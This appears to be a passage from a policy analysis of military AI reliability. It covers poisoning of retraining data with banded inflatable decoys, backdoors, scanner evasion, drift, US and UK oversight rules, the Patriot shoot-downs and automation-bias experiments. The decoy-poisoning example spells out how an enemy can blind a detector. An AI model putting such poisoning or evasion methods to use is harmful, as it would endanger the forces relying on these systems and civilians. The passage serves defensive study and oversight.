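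The 2% is the weakest assumption. A weekly round takes in less new data than a quarterly one, so it may carry less risk. But the same few reviewers would have to check 52 rounds a year instead of four, and would probably check each one less carefully.

The conflict is milder for reference data, because correcting a target record doesn't require a new model. A force that freezes its models can still update its database every day and have a second person approve each change.

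### Decoys that enter the training data

An enemy can exploit frequent retraining without bribing anyone. Suppose it sets out 300 inflatable launchers, each with a white band painted across the roof, in open fields where drones will see them. The detector marks them as launchers. Crews fly closer and find that they are inflatables, so annotators correctly label the pictures "not a launcher". In the next retraining, the model learns that a vehicle with a white band is harmless.

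Once the new version is in service, the enemy paints white bands on 60 real launchers. The old detector would have found 92% of them, or about 55. If the new one's detection rate is 10%, it will find six.

Every label in this example was correct when the annotators wrote it, so a label audit would have found nothing. The hashes would have matched, and the two people who approved the update would have acted honestly. The attack is data poisoning, but it also creates drift, because a white band means something different after the enemy paints it on real launchers. The fixed test set contains no white bands, so the model's score on it stays the same.

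If the force had frozen its model, it would have kept finding the real launchers, but also kept marking the inflatables, and might have wasted missiles on them. The enemy gains either way. The example is invented, but the war in Ukraine already involves both inflatable decoys and frequent retraining.

### Quarantined data

Developers can hold new data back until someone has examined it. The NSA guidance describes a version of this for Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker who edits pages shortly before a snapshot can get the changes copied before other editors correct them. The guidance cites an analysis that estimated up to 6.5% of Wikipedia is vulnerable to this, and it recommends copying the pages in random order or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them. An army that retrains its models on a fixed schedule, such as the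 first Monday of every month, runs a similar risk, because an observant enemy can put out decoys just before the retraining.

A waiting period is useful only if the reviewers ask whether the enemy could cheaply put the same feature on a real launcher. Checking the labels again would achieve little, because the reviewers already know that the banded vehicles are inflatables. The enemy could add a white band to a real launcher, so developers should add white bands to some pictures of real launchers before training, to stop the model from treating the band as evidence of an inflatable.

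Quarantine also makes the model older. In the earlier example of camouflage that changes every four weeks, each new version was up to date for only one week, so after two weeks of quarantine every version would arrive out of date.

### Silent running and staged release

In a silent run, the new model processes the same live pictures as the old one, but the staff see only the old model's recommendations. Engineers compare the two models' answers and look into the differences. If the models disagree on 3% of 1,000 vehicles a day, analysts have a manageable 30 cases to examine. Running both models roughly doubles the computing, so the small chip in an attack drone may not be able to handle it.

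A silent run would catch many bad updates, but in the decoy attack it would make the flawed update look like an improvement. During the trial, all the vehicles with white bands would still be inflatables, so when the new model disagreed with the old one about them, the new model would nearly always be right. The engineers would discover the weakness only if they also tested the new model on pictures of real launchers with white bands added.

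Staged release limits the damage from flaws the trial misses. If one brigade in ten gets the new version and the enemy paints its 60 launchers straight away, the force still finds about 50 of them. But the enemy can wait, leaving a few banded launchers in different sectors and painting the rest only when the force stops reacting to those few. Staged release also leaves the other nine brigades with the old model's weaknesses for longer.

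The force can reduce this risk by keeping the old model running after the release and sending an analyst every vehicle that the old model marks and the new one ignores. That would have shown an analyst the banded launchers. But it brings back much of the work on decoys that retraining was supposed to save, and the old model becomes less useful as a check as it ages.

Rollback is the last resort, and it works best if someone has decided in advance what will trigger it and who can order it. Rolling back restores the old model's weakness on netted vehicles. The developers also have to deal with the misleading pictures before they retrain the model, or the same fault will return.

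### What the NSA guidance covers

The NSA guidance advises operators to retrain regularly on the latest data, but it also warns that new data may be poisoned. Its main safeguard is to verify and validate the model every time new data or user feedback goes into it. It also recommends that developers keep a signed ledger that people can add to but not delete from, and that they abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check.

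The guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data. But later in 2025, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text gave language models little protection.

The guidance on securing AI data covers bad data at length and gives outdated models a chapter. It mentions insiders mainly as a threat to data that an organisation has already acquired. The advice is voluntary, so nobody verifies compliance. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages defence companies and the owners of national security systems to review the guidance.

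### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's binding policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, comes closer to settling when a changed model needs new tests. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) requires the armed services to monitor for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for more testing. This requirement covers outdated models well. Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon again if its algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures move substantially outside what they approved, although some defensive systems are exempt from this review.

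The Congressional Research Service (2026) reads the directive as requiring new testing and evaluation after any change to a system's operating state, for example through machine learning. On that reading, a service that retrained a weapon's detector every month would have to test it every month. Retesting checks that retraining hasn't undone what the testers verified, but the requirement also gives the service a reason to retrain less often.

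The directive requires defences against tampering and spoofing, so it also covers attacks on data. It repeatedly mentions interference by "unauthorized parties", which describes a hacker better than an insider, who is authorised by definition.

A bigger limitation is that the directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons. Maven recommends targets that people then approve, so the directive probably doesn't cover it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating a kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

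The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline was 3 September, and no new text appears to be public.

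Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, objected to the speed and asked in his letter to Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his argument that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded system into harming allies or civilians, because the host country could then restrict American bases or flights. If he is right, an attacker could benefit from a single wrong strike even if the weapon's overall accuracy stayed high.

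Several offices verify compliance with the directive. One of them, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks weapons independently of the programmes that build them. It judges whether the systems it oversees have met the testing standards, and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff of 94 by about half. Retraining models more often would give the remaining staff more versions to examine.

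The British rule, JSP 936, has a wider scope because it applies to AI across the Ministry of Defence and not just to weapons. The ministry published it in November 2024 under the title *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. JSP 936 deals with reliability and security throughout a system's life, so it covers all three failures at least in general terms. Compliance depends largely on senior officers each part of the ministry appoints to take responsibility for its AI. A named officer is easier to hold to account than a committee, but the officer works for the organisation that wants to use the system.

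### The memo of 9 January

Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026 on faster adoption conflicts with repeated testing. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), the memo requires arrangements that let the Pentagon deploy suppliers' latest models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth also writes in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

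The 30-day rule is a remedy for outdated commercial models, especially language models with old knowledge cut-offs. It doesn't help an image detector that has never seen a new type of net, unless the supplier has pictures of one.

Courtney, a Navy officer, writes that approving software for the armed services' networks routinely takes three to six months. If a supplier released a new model every two months and approval took four, each model would be two releases behind by the time it entered service. To speed things up, the memo created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the board could apparently waive its testing rules, at least under the wording Courtney quotes.

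The Pentagon's AI testing manual offers some protection. It requires the government to test models on data independent of the contractor's training data, and programme managers must have a process to detect and respond to changes in performance after fielding. But the managers run that process themselves, and Courtney points out that the memo's monthly reports focus more on new capabilities than on fielded ones that are drifting. He proposes quarterly joint reviews for the memo's priority projects and automatic monitoring for drift.

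Trump's June memorandum is also about speed, but it requires safeguards against suppliers. The government must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system or materially change it without federal approval. That passage includes no comparable safeguard against the government's own staff. The memorandum gave the Pentagon, through the NSA, and the intelligence chief 120 days to submit standard testing methods, some of which may remain classified.

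### The 2026 defence authorisation act

The annual defence act that became law in December 2025 addresses insiders more explicitly. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework that covers insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and the theft of AI systems, and then to make its contractors follow it. The Pentagon must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. The section requires a progress report after 180 days but sets no deadline for the framework itself.

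U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon the same 180 days to adopt a security policy for all its AI, including standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Neither section mentions drift. Their monitoring requirements concern security, so a Pentagon office could comply with both and still run a model that no longer recognised enemy vehicles.

Section 1533 requires a Pentagon team to develop a common framework for assessing model performance. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) gives the deadline as June 2027, which Courtney considers too late for projects already under way. The Pentagon may also apply the framework with less emphasis on safety than the text suggests, according to a Lawfare analysis.

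The Pentagon mostly verifies its own compliance with the act and reports to Congress, which can ask questions or change the law but doesn't run the tests. For the 2027 act, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models quickly. The programme and the framework could work together if incident reports reached the people who approve new versions.

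### SABER

Courtney's most serious concern is that testers and security specialists work separately. The Pentagon's testing manual doesn't require a formal phase in which specialists attack the model, so a system could pass its performance tests and still be easy to fool.

DARPA's SABER programme is developing ways to attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that DARPA gave BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in February to develop tools for this work. The company will use physical tricks, cyberattacks, electronic warfare and attacks on the AI itself to assess autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

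This approach has an advantage over TrojAI's scans of finished models because it tests the whole machine, including its sensors and radio links. Testers might find that a painted panel works only when a jammer has degraded the camera's video. SABER covers deliberate attacks, including poisoning, but it isn't designed to find honest mistakes in records or outdated models. It is also a research programme, so nobody has to pass its tests before fielding a system.

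DARPA officials say no method yet exists to assess deployed military AI for these vulnerabilities. The Army is still looking for ways to detect poisoning and to certify that training and test data are complete, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (2026). Companies can send it proposals until March 2031.

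## Why these failures make a system untrustworthy

If DARPA's officials are right that nobody can yet assess deployed military AI for hidden weaknesses, commanders rely on systems whose condition they can't fully check. The systems may still be right most of the time. The argument that they are untrustworthy is about what their users know, and it has four steps:

1. Users may act on a recommendation without checking it only if they have good grounds to believe that the system is still as reliable as it was in testing.
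2. Bad data, an outdated model or an insider can each break the link between the test result and the system's present reliability.
3. The recommendations often look the same after the link has broken.
4. So without continuing checks, users lack good grounds, even while the system is working well.

If this is right, two headquarters can run identical copies of a detector, but only the one that keeps testing its copy has a trustworthy system. Similarly, two identical parachutes aren't equally trustworthy if a rigger has inspected only one of them.

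### Good grounds and human error

Grounds for trust can be good without being certain. A soldier who takes cover when an untested rocket alarm goes off is acting sensibly, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes. Acting on a false launcher detection can kill a truck driver, so a staff needs much better evidence before it acts without checking.

One objection is that human analysts also err, and commanders act on their advice anyway. People do make such mistakes. On 1 March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes later reports, which CENTCOM had not publicly confirmed, that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired the missiles while responding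 to Iranian drones. Neither account explains what role software played.

So these errors would still occur without AI. But that doesn't excuse AI from the requirement, because people have to meet it too. Armed forces partly meet it by making pilots requalify, and colleagues often notice when an analyst is exhausted. An analyst's mistake also tends to affect only that analyst's work, whereas a fault in a model recurs wherever the model is installed. This difference is smaller when all the analysts use the same faulty database, as they did before the strike on Minab.

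### Links that break and links that never existed

Drift is the clearest example of a test score that no longer reflects how a system performs. The earlier detector was right about 87% of vehicles in its test but 61% once the use of nets had spread, even though nobody had changed the model. When an insider swaps the model after the test, the score doesn't apply to the replacement.

In some cases, the test score was never evidence of how the system would perform in use. If annotators mislabelled the test pictures, or someone planted a backdoor before the test, the score never measured how the detector handles the affected vehicles. The detector's test also never covered the target records.

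The possibility that a system will fail after a test is not enough to make it untrustworthy. A truck's brakes can fail too, and commanders don't call every truck untrustworthy. The argument also depends on how likely a failure is. Mechanics know roughly how fast brake pads wear and set inspection dates to match. Nobody knows how soon an enemy will change its nets, but it is very likely to do so over a long war. Old target records are also common. There is no public case of a backdoor in a military model, so the argument is weaker for backdoors than for drift and old records.

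A test result also loses its value gradually. If there is a 5% chance each month that something breaks the link between the result and the system's current performance, the chance that the link is still intact is 95% after one month, 74% after six and 54% after a year. A brigade that tested its detector last week in the valley where it is fighting has good grounds to trust it today. "Continuing checks" can mean daily or yearly checks, depending on how fast conditions change.

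### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing two British airmen in a Tornado and a US Navy pilot in an F/A-18, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). Patriot did not use machine learning, but the cases show what can happen when a crew trusts software outside the conditions it was designed for.

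Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for over 35 years, traces the problem in *Patriot Wars* to the origin of the system's automatic mode. The engagement logic came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and misidentification is much more likely. Early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the first instructions to crews were not to use it. But after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army grew complacent and came to rely on it.

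The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The board estimated that about 60 batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could kill someone. If the software misjudged one observation in a million, a test with 10,000 observations would have a 99% chance of showing no error, but two million observations in the field would produce two errors on average.

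Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Central Command blamed a faulty transponder, which should have identified the jet as friendly, and found that the crew had followed procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The Defense Science Board said the whole identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

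After that, Hawley writes, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a launch. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, which evidently looked real enough on the crew's screens to act on. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one of them fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found the F/A-18.

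People who have studied the shoot-downs disagree about the main cause. The general in charge of air defence spoke of "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that the central cause was the software choices made by senior procurement officials and contractors. The two explanations are fairly compatible, since the crews' trust would have done less harm with better software. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

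### Useful systems and limited tasks

Patriot also did its main job, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and called the missile defence a substantial success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. It may seem pedantic to call a system untrustworthy if it saves more lives than it takes.

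A system can be useful without being trustworthy. An army can sensibly use one it doesn't fully trust if it gains more than it loses, but it needs evidence that it does. For Patriot, that evidence came from independent checks. The board could count the eight successes because enough other sensors had observed those engagements. A pilot couldn't tell from a higher hit rate, like the one reported for Ukrainian drones with AI, whether the drone's recognition model still works.

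A better objection is that trust can be limited to particular tasks. Hawley, who takes this view, writes that crews should learn from experience when they can trust a system and when it needs closer attention, and that trust will always depend on the situation. It makes sense to trust Patriot against ballistic missiles but not to trust it to tell friendly aircraft from enemy weapons. A conclusion that a system is untrustworthy should therefore name the task, since a detector can be trustworthy for finding uncovered vehicles in a desert and for nothing else.

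Restricting a system to one task works only if something else can reliably tell when that task has come up. In the F/A-18 case, the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles only, which they handled well, but the software mistook interference for a ballistic missile. A staff can easily check whether its detector is in a desert, but checking that an object is a ballistic missile is much harder when the only evidence comes from the system whose use depends on the answer.

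### What reviewers would notice

The third step of the argument is that recommendations often look the same after the link has broken. Users did notice within a day or so that something was wrong with Grok in May 2025, but a box around a vehicle gives people less to notice. One might still expect reviewers to notice a large fall in accuracy.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, and reviewers catch 40% of the wrong ones. If the system's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, the staff act on 120 wrong recommendations instead of 30.

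| | 95% accurate, reviewers catch 40% | 80% accurate, reviewers catch 40% | 80% accurate, reviewers catch 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Errors acted on | 30 | 120 | 180 |

To keep the number of errors acted on at 30, the reviewers would have to catch 170 of the 200, or 85%, which is more than twice their usual rate.

In the middle column, the reviewers catch four times as many errors as before. A staff that counts its corrections each week, which takes almost no effort, would see this warning. But the count is misleading if the reviewers also become less attentive. In the last column they catch only 10% of errors, so they make 20 corrections, the same number as when the system was working properly, and the staff act on the other 180 errors.

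Reviewers have good reason to relax when a system has been right for months. Lyell and Coiera's review of automation research, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation bias errors when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The general who had asked about the Patriot crews described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and that expecting them to stay alert is unrealistic.

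### Redundancy

Unlike a human monitor, a second sensor doesn't lose concentration. If two detectors each miss 20% of launchers, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of launchers. This kind of redundancy can limit the effects of many faults even when no one knows what caused them, so it is one of the best answers to the argument that such faults make a system untrustworthy.

A second detector helps less if both detectors tend to miss the same launchers. Suppose each misses 20% of launchers overall, including 5% that a new net hides from both, and their other misses are independent. Both will then miss the same launcher 7.4% of the time, almost twice the 4% expected if all their misses were independent. Two models trained on the same poisoned pictures could miss the same launchers even more often.

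Redundant parts also need to be checked. The Tornado's transponder should have protected it from being misclassified, but it failed. At Minab, some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to the officials cited by Hindustan Times, so they were relying on a safeguard that didn't exist. Redundancy can give users good grounds for trust, but only if someone keeps testing whether the second system works and whether it fails at the same time as the first.

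### Experiments on accepting and rejecting advice

John Lee and Katrina See published an influential account of calibrated trust in 2004. They argue that too much trust leads people to misuse a system and too little leads them to stop using it. Besides calibration, they ask whether trust is specific to a particular function and moment, and how much it changes when the system's ability changes, which they call resolution. A reviewer who trusts a detector equally at 95% and 80% accuracy has poor resolution.

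*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people use advice in a military task. It surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

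Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted their first answer in about half the rounds. This suggests they switched in a little under half of the disagreements. Their own practice scores averaged 2.65 out of 5, hardly better than guessing, so one might expect them to switch more often for a well-tested adviser.

People with the least background in AI switched to its advice about 20% of the time, those with a middling background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. The pattern fits that explanation, but some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. The researchers also did not assign people's backgrounds at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

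### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials analysed and the public group did so in 9.0%. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, practice scores and knowledge of AI, they estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public group.

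This is encouraging, but the study doesn't establish that military training caused the difference, because the cadets were volunteers from one course and the public was surveyed three years earlier in several countries. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also warns that a system's interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

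The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, against 45.1% for the public. These figures are probably too high. Only about half of the advice was correct, so rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of all trials would mean that cadets turned down almost nine in ten correct suggestions. But the cadets had got 77% of the practice pictures right, so most of the correct advice presumably matched the answer they had already given, and keeping that answer wouldn't count as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues themselves point out that people may have kept their answers because they were confident, not because they distrusted the AI.

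The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, while the public sample made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, and in ordinary life it would be. In the experiment, however, that adviser was no more accurate than the other one, and participants had no good way to find this out because they got feedback only in the practice rounds. The cadets used the test record as a careful user should, but it didn't help them because it was unrelated to how the adviser was performing. A force that relies on an old test score is in much the same position.

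### Distrust after an error

People can also reject advice that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. Ding counts the Vincennes among the cases where software development decisions were central, so the crew may not deserve all the blame.

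The West Point study doesn't measure what happens after users see an aid fail, but Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which a failure increased people's distrust even of a system that was normally very reliable. This distrust can be an overreaction. If a detector is wrong 5% of the time, a user who checks 20 recommendations has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error, and learns almost nothing new from it.

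The Patriot shoot-downs produced distrust on a much larger scale. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who says many allied pilots came to believe that Patriot was more dangerous to them than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. An American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, though this may have been another case of mistaken identity more than a result of fear. The Defense Science Board says the pilot's side had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system.

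After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because units often have too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force had good reason to distrust Patriot's identification of aircraft, but the restriction also disabled the missile defence, which had worked.

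Hawley warns that people can also supervise too closely. A crew that insists on approving every shot may be overwhelmed when many missiles arrive at once. Closer supervision, which can remedy too much trust in one task, can therefore cause deaths in another.

### What a clean scan is worth

Users therefore need to keep checking the system. Checks don't give certainty either, so users also need to judge how much a good result should reassure them.

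Suppose that someone has tampered with 2% of the models an army buys. A scan catches 80% of these and raises a false alarm for 10% of the clean ones. For 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 models with tampering | 16 | 4 |
| 980 clean models | 98 | 882 |

Of the 886 models that pass the scan, 4 have been altered, so a model that passes still has about a 0.45% chance of having been altered. Of the 114 models that set off an alarm, only 16 have been altered, or about 14%. An army that threw away every model that set off an alarm would lose 98 unaltered models to get rid of 16 altered ones.

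A better response to an alarm is to run a second test. If a different kind of scan has the same error rates and makes unrelated mistakes, it will flag about 13 of the 16 altered models and 10 of the 98 clean ones that the first scan flagged. About 57% of the models flagged twice would then be altered. The second scan adds much less if both look for the same traces in the weights.

The 2% tampering rate is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. If 10% of models had been tampered with, a model that passed the scan would still have a 2.4% chance of having been altered, and an alarm would be right 47% of the time. The 80% detection rate could also be wrong, because an attacker may have studied the scanner, as researchers in the TrojAI programme did when they designed an attack to evade one. If the scan caught only 20% of altered models, a clean result would leave a risk of 1.8%, barely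 below the 2% risk before the scan.

A risk of 0.45% may well be good enough for a model that suggests supply routes, since a driver who meets a blocked road can turn round. For a model that proposes targets, a staff would probably want a second sensor as well. The risk also grows with the number of models in use. If a force uses 150 models that have passed the scan, the chance that at least one has been altered is about 49%.

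The calculation shows that the argument doesn't make every military AI untrustworthy. Good grounds for trusting a model don't require proof that nobody has tampered with it. A scan, a recent field sample and a good record of changes can together be enough. The staff needs to repeat these checks, because a scan can't detect drift and somebody could replace the model the day after it passes a scan.

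### Harm from suspicion alone

An enemy can benefit from users' doubts about a model without tampering with it. Hershkovitz (2026) points out in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that poison which stays dormant until a crisis leaves defenders unsure whether a model is clean. Attackers can often cause harm with few resources, while defenders need many to detect it, verify their systems and restore them. A false claim of poisoning takes even fewer resources, and defenders still have to do much the same checking.

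Suppose a staff finds 80 of 100 enemy launchers with its detector and would find 50 by hand. The enemy then announces online that it planted a backdoor in the detector a year ago. If the staff switches the detector off, the announcement will have kept 30 launchers from being found.

The staff can't disprove the enemy's claim to have planted a backdoor, because even a clean scan leaves some risk. But the claim should raise their estimated 2% chance of a backdoor only if the enemy would be more likely to make it after planting one than without one. An enemy with a working backdoor has a strong reason to keep quiet, since a warning would make the staff look for it. A boast without details should therefore leave the estimate roughly unchanged, or even lower it slightly.

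A message that names a trigger deserves more attention because the staff can test it. But even if the trigger works, the enemy might have found a natural blind spot, perhaps using a leaked copy of the model, and presented it as a backdoor to discredit the detector's other results. The staff should therefore keep using the detector for vehicles without the trigger while they investigate.

Regular checks also help against rumours that a detector can't be trusted. A test from last week would at least show that it still finds ordinary launchers. Staff who haven't tested it for a year have no such evidence, and may abandon a detector that works.

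Hershkovitz advises the people responsible for military missions to assume that some poisoning will happen and to prepare procedures for working under uncertainty. He also recommends exercises that test how analysts behave when an AI's output is plausible but unreliable. These exercises could include the opposite case, a false rumour about a sound model. If the staff in the example responded to the rumour by checking every recommendation by hand, and the delay meant they found 65 launchers instead of 80, the loss of 15 would be half the loss from switching the detector off.
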